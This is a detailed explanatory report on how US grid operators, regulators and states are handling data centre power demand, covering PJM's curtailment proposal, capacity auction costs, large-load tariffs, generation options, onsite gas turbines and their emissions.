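PJM tried to combine early connection with compulsory cuts in power use. Its two most recent capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in future years, had each fallen more than 6 GW short of its target. On 13 August 2026 it asked FERC to approve Interim Resource Adequacy Service, as Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes. The plan covered new sites of at least 50 MW opening after 1 June 2027.

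A developer could have avoided the duty by bringing new generating capacity to the grid. If a 1 GW campus had brought 600 MW, PJM could have called for cuts only to the other 400 MW. The new capacity would generally have had to take part in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years, to stop developers from relabelling existing plants as new.

PJM would have ordered cuts only when supplies ran dangerously low. It would first have used the available power plants, called on customers who reduce their demand when prices rise, and cut non-firm trade with neighbouring regions. It would then have cut the uncovered demand of new data centres, before turning to existing customers who are paid to reduce their use in emergencies. Data centres that cut their demand could have received up to half the rate that PJM charges power plants for failing to deliver. From 2029, PJM would also have stopped buying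 capacity for the uncovered demand, so that that demand didn't raise prices for everyone else.

FERC rejected nearly all of this on 9 October, keeping only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large customers. Its main objection was that PJM was intruding on the states' authority over retail customers. FERC wrote that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). FERC also found that PJM had not shown the proposals to be reasonable and not unduly discriminatory, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. For instance, the plan would have given two identical campuses without their own supply different rights if one opened in May 2027 and the other in July.

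FERC does regulate some arrangements that involve data centres. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that when FERC ordered the new services for shared sites in December 2025, it rejected arguments that the whole matter belonged to the states. Those services, like SPP's, are optional forms of transmission service. PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on customers who had not asked for them, which probably made it harder to defend.

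FERC's ruling leaves curtailment largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM's states share a pool of power plants. If Virginia required its data centres to cut demand and Ohio did not, Ohio's customers would benefit from Virginia's cuts, and Virginia might lose new projects to Ohio. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others. PJM may file a revised plan, but to avoid FERC's objection, it would have to leave more decisions to state regulators.

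PJM's independent market monitor wanted a stricter rule that kept new large customers off the grid until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint on the subject, RTO Insider reported. A waiting rule would be safer for existing customers because it would not rely on data centres to reduce their demand, but it would leave the grid's spare capacity unused for most of the year.

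### Whether the cuts arrive when needed

Existing customers depend on these cuts in the few hours when they most need them, but developers then have an incentive to keep running. If the penalty for ignoring an instruction were $500 per megawatt-hour, the reference campus would do better to pay it, because its chips earn more than twice that. Contracts therefore need penalties above the value of the computing, or a switch that the utility controls, as in Texas. In October 2026, FERC conditionally accepted tougher rules from MISO, the grid operator for the central states, for customers who are paid to reduce demand and fall short, according to Troutman Energy Report.

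Long emergencies are harder to cover. In February 2021, Texas had blackouts for about 70 hours. A 1 GW campus that stopped for that long would lose 70 GWh, more than three times the yearly loss in the load-curve example. Most site batteries would run down within hours. When PJM plans for shortages, it counts a four-hour battery at 22% of its rated capacity, so a 1 GW battery would count as 220 MW.

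Sudden cuts in demand can also cause trouble. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same moment, removing some 1,500 MW of demand. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. FERC (2026) has told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, to submit its first standards for large loads by 31 December 2026. The corporation has also asked for permission to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, which would make them directly responsible for meeting such standards.

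Diesel generators can cover long cuts if fuel deliveries continue, and PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) explicitly allowed data centres to switch to backup generation. If the campus in the load-curve example used software to cut 0.4 GW and diesel engines for the rest, the engines would run for 25 hours a year and produce 7 GWh. Many existing backup engines in the US may emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, the campus's engines would emit about 45 tonnes a year. Engines that met the strictest current limits would emit about 6 tonnes.

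Even the higher figure is small compared with a power plant's annual emissions, but the engines would release the pollution close to the site, often on hot days when smog is already bad. Several campuses in one county would run their engines during the same hours. Federal air rules also restrict the use of engines permitted only for emergencies, so a developer that plans to rely on them may need a stricter permit. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring cleaner engines or batteries as a condition of early connection. A developer gaining billions of dollars from an earlier start could afford them.

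## Who pays for new grid and generation capacity

Flexible demand can postpone new lines and power plants, but data centres that grow this fast will eventually need both. Utilities recover the cost through electricity bills, and a data centre's own bill may not cover all the costs it adds to the system. Other customers' bills can rise if they share the cost of its new lines, or if its demand pushes up the price of generating capacity. Their bills can also fall if the data centre helps pay for equipment the utility already has.

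### How one campus changes other customers' bills

A utility typically adds up the cost of its high-voltage network and divides it among customers by their demand at the peak. Suppose its customers have a combined peak of 9 GW and pay $600 million a year for the network. The 1 GW reference campus then connects, and the utility builds lines for it that cost $150 million a year in financing, depreciation and upkeep. The campus accounts for a tenth of the new peak, so it pays a tenth of the new $750 million total, or $75 million, which is half the cost of its own lines. The other customers pay $675 million, 12.5% more than before.

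Capacity prices can rise even if the campus needs no new lines. In a capacity market, every power plant receives the price of the most expensive one the region needs. Suppose a region buys 100 GW at $100 per megawatt per day. The campus adds 1 GW of demand, and the grid operator has to accept a dearer plant at $110. Existing customers then pay an extra

100,000 MW × $10 × 365 days = $365 million a year

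The campus pays only $40 million for its own capacity. The extra $365 million goes to the owners of existing plants, who would have supplied the same capacity at the old price.

Other customers pay less, however, when the network has spare capacity. If the first utility needs only $10 million a year of new equipment, the total rises to $610 million and the campus pays $61 million of it. Other customers pay $549 million, 8.5% less than before. In this example, their bills fall if the new equipment costs less than about $67 million a year. The same applies to power plants with spare capacity, and the IEA adds that steady demand helps because expensive equipment then runs for more hours.

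### PJM's capacity auctions

In PJM, the price of capacity rose more than elevenfold over four auctions, each covering a year that starts in June. The last column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, of how much more an auction cost than it would have without data centres.

| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
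| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Utility Dive, 2026) gives the monitor's total for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges.

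A household that needs 2 kW at the peak would pay about $21 a year at the first price and $237 at the latest, if its supplier passed on the full auction price. Many customers pay less because their suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts, which is why the auction total is not the total cost to customers, according to PJM (2026).

The last three prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed with state governors. The cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the 2026/27 auction alone, Utility Dive reported. It also limits how much of the total the monitor can attribute to data centres, which probably explains part of the decline in their share. The cap covers one more auction, scheduled for December 2026.

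Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion charged to customers for 2027/28 relates to data centres that developers had not yet built. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that year's 5,250 MW increase in forecast demand to data centres. If the forecast is too high, customers will have paid because of a predicted shortage that did not occur.

High prices should attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and the auction's one-year commitment, since a company building a plant to last for decades can't rely on a single year's price.

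Data centres are not the only cause of the higher prices. The 2025/26 auction was also the first in which PJM applied stricter ratings of how reliably each plant runs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model in *Full of Cold Air* and estimate that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the data centre industry. Their estimate doesn't refute the monitor's, because an error that makes PJM buy too much capacity costs more when data centres have already made capacity scarce. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count some of the cost twice.

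Capacity charges are only one part of an electricity bill. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to Utility Dive. By a rough calculation, about $7 billion of the increase came from capacity, since its higher price applied only from June. Most of the rest probably came from higher energy prices. In New Jersey, where utilities buy power for their customers on these markets, average bills rose by 17–20% in 2025.

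### Why other studies find lower rates

Wiser and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, compared US states from 2019 to 2024. They found that electricity prices generally stayed flat or fell, after inflation, where demand grew most. North Dakota's demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and its average price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by about 1 cent. The comparison covers all kinds of demand, and data centres tend to choose states with cheap power, so it can't show how much data centres lowered prices.

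Much of the difference from PJM comes from spare capacity, which many grids still had in 2019 and which new customers helped to pay for. Market design matters too, because where a utility owns its plants and regulators set its rates, a new plant adds its own cost to bills but doesn't raise the price paid to every existing plant. The study also ends before June 2025, when customers began paying PJM's first high capacity price.

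In 2024 the Virginia legislature's research commission found that data centres were paying the cost of serving them. But it projected that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, because the utility would need many new lines and power plants.

### What a large-load tariff requires

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very big customers. It usually combines a minimum payment, a long contract, collateral and a fee for leaving early. Regulators want the customer to keep paying for lines built for it, even if its plans change.

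In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) adopted AEP Ohio's proposed settlement over a rival one. The state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the utility's proposal, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the other (PUCO, 2025). The advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' plan would have shifted more costs onto households.

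Suppose the reference campus reserves 1,000 MW but uses only 500 MW. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, it pays demand charges on at least 85% of what it reserved:

billed demand = 1,000 MW × 0.85 = 850 MW

The campus therefore pays 1.7 times the normal charge for each megawatt it uses. Under the utility's previous tariff, the minimum was 65%, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, and the campus would have paid 1.3 times the normal charge. At an assumed charge of $6 per kilowatt per month, it would pay $61 million a year under the new tarift, compared with $36 million if it paid only for the capacity it used. Sites below about 117 MW have a somewhat lower minimum, and the tariff doesn't apply to sites below 25 MW.

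The contract runs for eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. Over the full 12 years, the minimum charges for the campus would total about $660 million. A developer must post half of that, $330 million, as collateral unless it has a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Like connection deposits, this requirement falls mainly on smaller developers.

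A customer can leave early starting five years after the build-up, for a fee equal to three years' minimum charges. Because the contract then has exactly three years left, leaving at that point saves nothing in minimum charges, and leaving later costs more than staying. According to Power Magazine, the settlement directs AEP Ohio to propose returning exit fees and seized collateral to its retail customers.

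These terms deter speculators more than they restrain rich developers. The half-used campus would pay an extra $25 million a year for unused capacity, which is less than it would earn in two days from renting out its chips. A developer with customers waiting might well reserve more capacity than it needs and accept the charge, but one with no tenant would owe tens of millions of dollars a year with no income.

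Requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW when developers had to pay for a study, and developers then signed contracts for only 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The study cost at most $100,000, so many of the projects that dropped out at that step can't have been far advanced. Including the 12,219 MW signed before the tariff, the utility had 17,861 MW under contract in February 2026. The tariff initially exempted those earlier contracts, so its stricter terms covered less than a third of the total.

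The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes how much the tariff achieved. It argues in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that the utility never used the 30,000 MW in its planning forecasts. If so, the tariff prevented less overbuilding than the fall in requests suggests. Manufacturers and other large customers have also challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court because it singles out one industry.

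*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Buckeye Institute, 2026), a report from a free-market think tank, warns that the terms will drive data centres to other states. The largest developers don't seem to have left. The parent company, AEP, has since seen its contracted large loads rise by 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a single 10.4 GW site in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

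AEP Ohio's minimum payment mostly covers network costs, since Ohio customers can choose who supplies their electricity. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers, with minimum payments for both network and generation. From January 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the network capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. A campus that reserved 1,000 MW but used half of it would pay for 850 MW of network capacity and 600 MW of generating capacity. Dominion proposed a 14-year minimum contract for this class, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute.

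### Paying for lines and bringing power plants

A utility can also ask the developer to pay for new lines before construction starts. In the first example, the campus would pay $150 million a year for its own lines, plus a tenth of the old $600 million. Other customers' network bills would fall by 10% instead of rising by 12.5%. Upfront payment is harder to apply to a line that serves several customers, because the first to arrive may pay for capacity that later ones use. Regulators can require the later customers to reimburse the first for part of the cost.

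AEP Ohio uses a weaker version, under which a developer that cancels a project or delays it by more than a year must repay all construction costs. The cost guarantees that FERC sought in June would also apply when a project never opens or uses less power than planned, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

None of this prevents a rise in capacity prices. The data centre has to bring new generation to do that. If the campus in the capacity example added 1 GW of reliable supply, the price could stay at $100. A contract with an existing plant would not help, because it would take 1 GW away from everyone else.

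Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, wants data centres to contract for their own generation. PJM would buy capacity for those that don't in a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, so that their demand no longer affected the price for households. PJM has instead chosen a one-time "backstop" auction to cover its shortfall of about 6.8 GW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM expects the plan to work only if states protect their retail customers from the costs. PJM's separate plan to curtail data centres without their own supply mostly failed at FERC in October.

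Some developers are adding generation alongside their data centres. *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) describes a SoftBank project in Ohio that would pair about 10 GW of data centres with 10.2 GW of gas plants. Even with that much generation, the site would still rely on the grid's reserves when plants break down or need maintenance, unless it could reduce its demand.

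### Pledges, binding rules and tax breaks

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. In the capacity example, the campus could pay its own $40 million bill in full and still cost other customers $365 million, because no rule allows PJM to charge it for its effect on the price.

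Ohio has made part of the pledge binding. PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio in August to buy electricity separately for any data centre that returns to the utility's default supply, and to charge that data centre the full cost. The order keeps the cost of these purchases out of the default price that households pay, but it doesn't change the regional capacity price.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Cost it addresses |
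|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's minimum payments | Binding since July 2025 | Network |
| Ohio's order on default supply | Binding since August 2026 | Electricity purchases |
| Dominion's minimum payments | Approved, start in January 2027 | Network and generation |
| PJM's price cap | Binding, one auction left | Capacity |
| FERC's cost guarantees | Grid operators filed proposals in November | Transmission upgrades |
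| PJM's backstop auction | Proposed to FERC in August | New generation |
| White House pledge | Voluntary | Generation and grid costs |

Donations are also voluntary, and much smaller. In August, five data centre owners agreed to contribute to a fund that helps AEP Ohio customers with their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the total at $18 million, while *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) puts it at $8.4 million, enough to help about 21,000 people. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of the amount the monitor attributed to data centres in July's auction.

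State tax breaks work against these protections, because residents may lose as taxpayers even if they gain as electricity customers. Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. If the reference campus's equipment costs $20 billion, exemption from a 6% tax saves its owner $1.2 billion. The owner saves again whenever it replaces the chips. The initial $1.2 billion would cover the campus's $75 million annual share of network costs for 16 years. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the legislature's research commission.

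States have begun to withdraw these incentives. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counts 47 data centre measures that became law in the 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July. Nine reduced incentives and two increased them, both in April 2025. About 11% of the bills in these sessions proposed new or larger incentives, down from 32% in his earlier survey. Most existing tax breaks probably remain, since nine laws can't have ended them everywhere.

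### If the demand doesn't arrive

A power line can last 40 years or more, much longer than any of these contracts. The table returns to the first example, in which the utility has built lines that cost $150 million a year and other customers used to pay $600 million.

| What the campus does | Campus pays ($ million a year) | Others pay ($ million a year) | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1 GW and pays for its own lines | 210 | 540 | −10% |
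| Uses 1 GW and shares the cost | 75 | 675 | +12.5% |
| Uses 0.5 GW, with an 85% minimum | 65 | 685 | +14% |
| Uses 0.5 GW, with no minimum | 39 | 711 | +18% |
| Never opens, with no guarantee | 0 | 750 | +25% |

The minimum payment recovers most of what other customers would lose if the campus used only half the capacity it reserved. The larger problem in this example is that the campus pays only half the cost of its lines even at full use, and the minimum payment does not change that.

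If a developer goes bankrupt, the utility can keep the collateral. Other customers normally pay any remaining costs, unless regulators find that the utility spent imprudently and make its shareholders absorb the loss. A new customer may eventually use the spare lines, but only if it wants to build in the same place. The risk is greatest when one developer dominates. An 85% minimum on the 10.4 GW Ohio site would be 8.8 GW, close to the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers in recent years, so few other customers could replace the developer if it failed.

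Who bears the loss on a power plant depends on who owns it. Independent companies own most plants in PJM, and they bear the loss if prices fall after they build. Customers can still overpay for a year of capacity if PJM buys it based on a demand forecast that is too high. Where a utility owns the plant, regulators usually let it charge customers for the plant over decades, so those customers keep paying after a data centre leaves.

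Long contracts would encourage companies to build in PJM, but whoever signs them would take on this risk. At July's price, 15-year contracts for the missing 6.8 GW would cost about $12 billion, and new plants may well need a higher price. Lahvis and colleagues support longer commitments but warn about the risk to existing customers. If data centres sign the contracts, they must pay for as long as they are solvent. If PJM signs for the whole region, households and other businesses could owe whatever remains when a data centre closes, unless their states have assigned the cost to someone else.

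## Long-term power supply and its emissions

Anyone who signs a long contract for a new power plant is betting on AI demand decades ahead. Like power lines, many power plants take much longer to build than data centres. A new gas turbine can take five years to arrive, and a large reactor takes longer still. A gas plant runs for about 30 years and a reactor for 60 or more. Owners typically write off AI chips over five or six years, so a gas plant that opened at the same time as a data centre could outlast five generations of its chips.

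Developers favour whichever power source they can get first, even if a slower one would be cheaper or cleaner over its lifetime, because they have so much money tied up in the data centre itself. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear plant.

### Comparing the sources

Most of the costs below are estimates that the investment bank Lazard published in June 2025 for new American plants without subsidies. The emissions are medians from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 review and include construction and fuel supply. The lead times are approximate and exclude long waits for a grid connection.

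| Source | Lead time | Cost ($ per MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2-equivalent per MWh) | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | 5 years or more for a new turbine order | 48–109 | 0.49 | Any time |
| Solar | 1–3 years | 38–78 | 0.05 | Daytime |
| Onshore wind | 2–4 years | 37–86 | 0.01 | When it is windy |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years | 50–131 | Slightly above solar | Daytime and some hours after dark |
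| Existing nuclear | None | About 30 to run, but buyers pay more | 0.01 | Nearly always |
| Restarted nuclear | 3–4 years | About 110 by analysts' estimates for one plant | 0.01 | Nearly always |
| New large reactor | 10–15 years | 141–220 | 0.01 | Nearly always |
| Small modular reactor | First units around 2030 | No commercial record | 0.01 | Nearly always |
| Geothermal | 3–7 years | 66–109 | 0.04 | Nearly always |

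Gas turbine prices have risen since Lazard made its estimates, so the lower end of the gas range is probably out of date.

Solar and wind are cheap and quick to build, but a data centre runs day and night. Four-hour batteries can supply it through an evening but not through a cloudy, windless week. Solar panels and batteries at the data centre also replace little of its grid connection. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, modelled a developer with $100 million to spend on them. The site needed about 6% less grid capacity if its demand was nearly constant, and 13% less if demand rose and fell with the time of day.

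New large reactors have the worst record on time and cost. The two newest American ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt, and opened seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. Supporters of small modular reactors, which typically produce up to 300 MW each, hope to cut costs by making many identical units in factories, but the first ones will not have that advantage. Ontario has budgeted C$20.9 billion for four 300 MW reactors at its Darlington site, or about C$17,400 (roughly US$12,500) per kilowatt.

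Conventional geothermal plants need natural reservoirs of hot water, which few places have. Newer designs drill into hot, dry rock and pump water through it. They could work in many more regions, but companies have operated them only on a small scale.

### Contracts and power delivered

Technology companies have announced far more capacity than they have received, especially from new kinds of plant.

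| Source | Announced or contracted for data centres | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind | More than 40 TWh a year in contracts signed in 2025 | Many plants in operation |
| Onsite gas | More than 100 GW planned worldwide | About 2.5 GW complete or nearly so, of 50 GW tracked by satellite |
| Existing nuclear | Up to 1.9 GW for Amazon from one plant, among other deals | Plants already running, so no new supply |
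| Restarted nuclear | About 1.45 GW at two plants | None by late October 2026 |
| Small modular reactors | 45 GW, mostly conditional | None |
| Geothermal | Up to 150 MW each for Google and Meta, among other deals | A 3.5 MW pilot for Google in Nevada since 2023 |

The technology sector signed about 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. The renewable power it has under contract now equals almost half of the electricity data centres use, although some of the plants are still under construction.

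The figure for small reactors is the least reliable guide to future supply. It grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later, equivalent to 150 reactors of 300 MW each. The IEA describes the agreements as conditional, so buyers can generally withdraw if a reactor is late or too expensive. One start-up, Deep Fission, has announced reactors to supply 12.5 GW to data centres and other large customers.

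Restarts of closed plants are closer to producing power. Three American plants with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW are preparing to reopen: Palisades in Michigan, Crane at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Microsoft has contracted for Crane's 835 MW and Google for most of Duane Arnold's output. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026).

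Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, had finished the last major repairs and begun testing by July, according to *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026). At the end of October, US energy secretary Chris Wright said the plant would restart before the end of the year (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*). Its electricity will go mainly to rural cooperatives.

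The three restarts together could supply only about two campuses of the reference size, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to be restarted.

The IEA projects that power plants will generate just over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030. Renewables would provide about 360 TWh, gas 340 TWh and nuclear nearly 120 TWh. Coal would provide about a fifth of the total, mostly in China. Nearly all of the nuclear power would have to come from large existing reactors.

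### How governments and buyers get plants built

A **power purchase agreement** gives a plant's owner a predictable income, which makes it easier to borrow. Suppose a solar developer needs $50 per megawatt-hour to repay its lenders, and a technology company guarantees that price for 15 years. When the market price is $35, the company pays the developer $15. When it is $70, the developer pays the company $20. The solar farm can be far from the data centre, because many of these contracts involve only payments between the developer and the company, not delivery of electricity.

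**Government loans** reduce the cost of borrowing. The US Energy Department is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three restarts, including $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold that it finalised on 8 September (Walton, 2026, *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*). If the federal interest rate is two percentage points below a private lender's, the plant's owner saves $38 million in the first full year, or about $8 per megawatt-hour from the 615 MW plant. But taxpayers bear part of the loss if the project fails.

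Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that public money for restarts should go towards making the plants safer. Engineers designed most American reactors for the weather of the 1970s and 1980s, and Lyman told the Associated Press that owners are not spending enough to update them. The government could answer this objection by making safety upgrades a condition of each loan.

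A state can also **buy or build capacity itself**. In June 2025 New York's governor directed the state's power authority to develop at least 1 GW of new nuclear capacity. A public owner can wait longer for a return than a private company, but the state's residents may have to cover any cost overruns.

**Faster licensing** would shorten only part of the delay for new reactors. A May 2025 presidential order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications within 18 months. Vogtle's owners applied in 2008 and received their licences in 2012, and the second reactor opened in 2024. An 18-month review would have saved about two and a half of those 16 years. The savings could be larger for small reactors if the regulator approved one design and then allowed many copies with little further review.

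Building on public land saves a developer from having to find a site. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites have room for large plants and a history of nuclear work, but a developer there still has to wait for turbines or reactors.

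### Generating gas power on site

Clean power plants that can run day and night are slow to build, so many American developers plan to burn gas at their data centres. Some want to generate their own power permanently. Others would use gas turbines until the grid connection is ready and then keep them as backup.

A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines. Suppose the 1 GW reference campus uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, and their breakdowns are independent. With ten turbines, all would be working 60% of the time (0.95^10), so the campus would be short of full power for 40% of the year. The table also shows results for less reliable turbines.

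| Turbines | Installed capacity (GW) | Time short of 1 GW in a year, at 95% availability | At 85% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3,500 hours | 7,000 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 | 27 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 | 28 minutes | 150 hours |
| 17 | 1.7 | Under a minute | 15 hours |
| 20 | 2.0 | Under a second | 20 minutes |

Data centres commonly aim for power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. The IEA finds that reliable onsite supply requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the site's demand, and sometimes more. Extra turbines don't help if the only gas pipeline fails, so a site may also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

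Turbines also can't follow the sudden swings in power demand from AI workloads, so batteries have to cover the difference. The IEA cites a training site whose demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill, and once running it can change its output by only half its capacity in a minute.

Spare equipment makes onsite power expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in some US states pay as little as $60 for grid power. At $200 rather than $60, the campus would pay nearly $1 billion a year more for its 7 TWh. That is less than a tenth of its yearly income from renting out chips, so onsite power would still be worth buying if it let the site open even a few months earlier. In Europe,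 where gas costs about three times as much as in the United States, onsite power would cost up to $300 per megawatt-hour.

Whether onsite gas is faster depends on getting turbines. Manufacturers worldwide took 70% more orders in 2025 than in 2024, but the leading ones can make only 50–60 GW a year. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW by July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By August, Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Together, the two backlogs equal more than three years of the leading manufacturers' combined output.

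Data centres are only one cause of the gas turbine shortage. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the 2025 orders, mostly for purposes other than data centres. Of the 54 GW that American buyers ordered, the IEA traced about 10% directly to data centres, although utilities probably ordered more to serve them. The shortage may last, since Siemens Energy thinks high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

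Many of the announced onsite projects will therefore be late or never open. The IEA tracked 63 of them using satellite images. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of their capacity, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. The share that was complete or nearly complete had stayed at about 5%. Estimates of the American pipeline's capacity vary widely. The IEA's April report implies roughly 90 GW, while *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides from June, gives 47 GW.

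The IEA expects 15–27 GW of onsite gas plants worldwide in 2030. Because some turbines would be kept as spares, these plants could serve 9–20 GW of demand. In the United States, they would cover only 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity, so most new sites would still need the grid.

### Air pollution from xAI's turbines

The best-known onsite gas plants belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI brought more than 400 MW of turbines to its first Memphis data centre in 2024 and 2025, then removed some of them when a 150 MW grid connection opened. It put turbines for its second site, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

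In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary over the Southaven plant. The NAACP alleges that the companies installed at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, without air permits. It estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). These gases help form smog, which damages the lungs.

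Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reported that aerial images showed the company still running them in defiance of federal rules. On 30 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case. She found that the plant was not a "mobile source" under federal rules and that the state's view did not bind the court. The court has not yet ruled on whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls.

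If the complaint's estimate is right, the plant would emit about 0.36 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour at full output. Old diesel backup engines may emit much more per kilowatt-hour, but these turbines can run all year. They would emit about 1,500 tonnes a year, over 30 times as much as the old diesel engines in the earlier example of flexible demand. Catalytic filters typically remove most of a turbine's nitrogen oxides, so a permit that required them would greatly reduce the harm.

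Fines alone may not persuade a developer to wait for a permit. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. At the reference campus's chip rental rate of $1.25 per kilowatt-hour, 495 MW would support about $15 million of rental a day. An order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent.

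### Emissions from one campus and from the sector

Burning gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat. A combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to run a second turbine, converts at least half of that heat into electricity, so it emits up to 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour generated. On that supply, the reference campus would emit

7,000,000 MWh × 0.4 = 2.8 million tonnes a year

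A gas plant serving the campus would emit 84 million tonnes over a 30-year life. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes the campus 3.2 days, would account for about 25,000 tonnes of that.

Onsite turbines are usually less efficient. The IEA assumes that they convert 40% of the heat into electricity, which gives 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour and 3.5 million tonnes a year. These figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, which is one reason the life-cycle figure for combined-cycle gas is 0.49 tonnes instead of 0.4.

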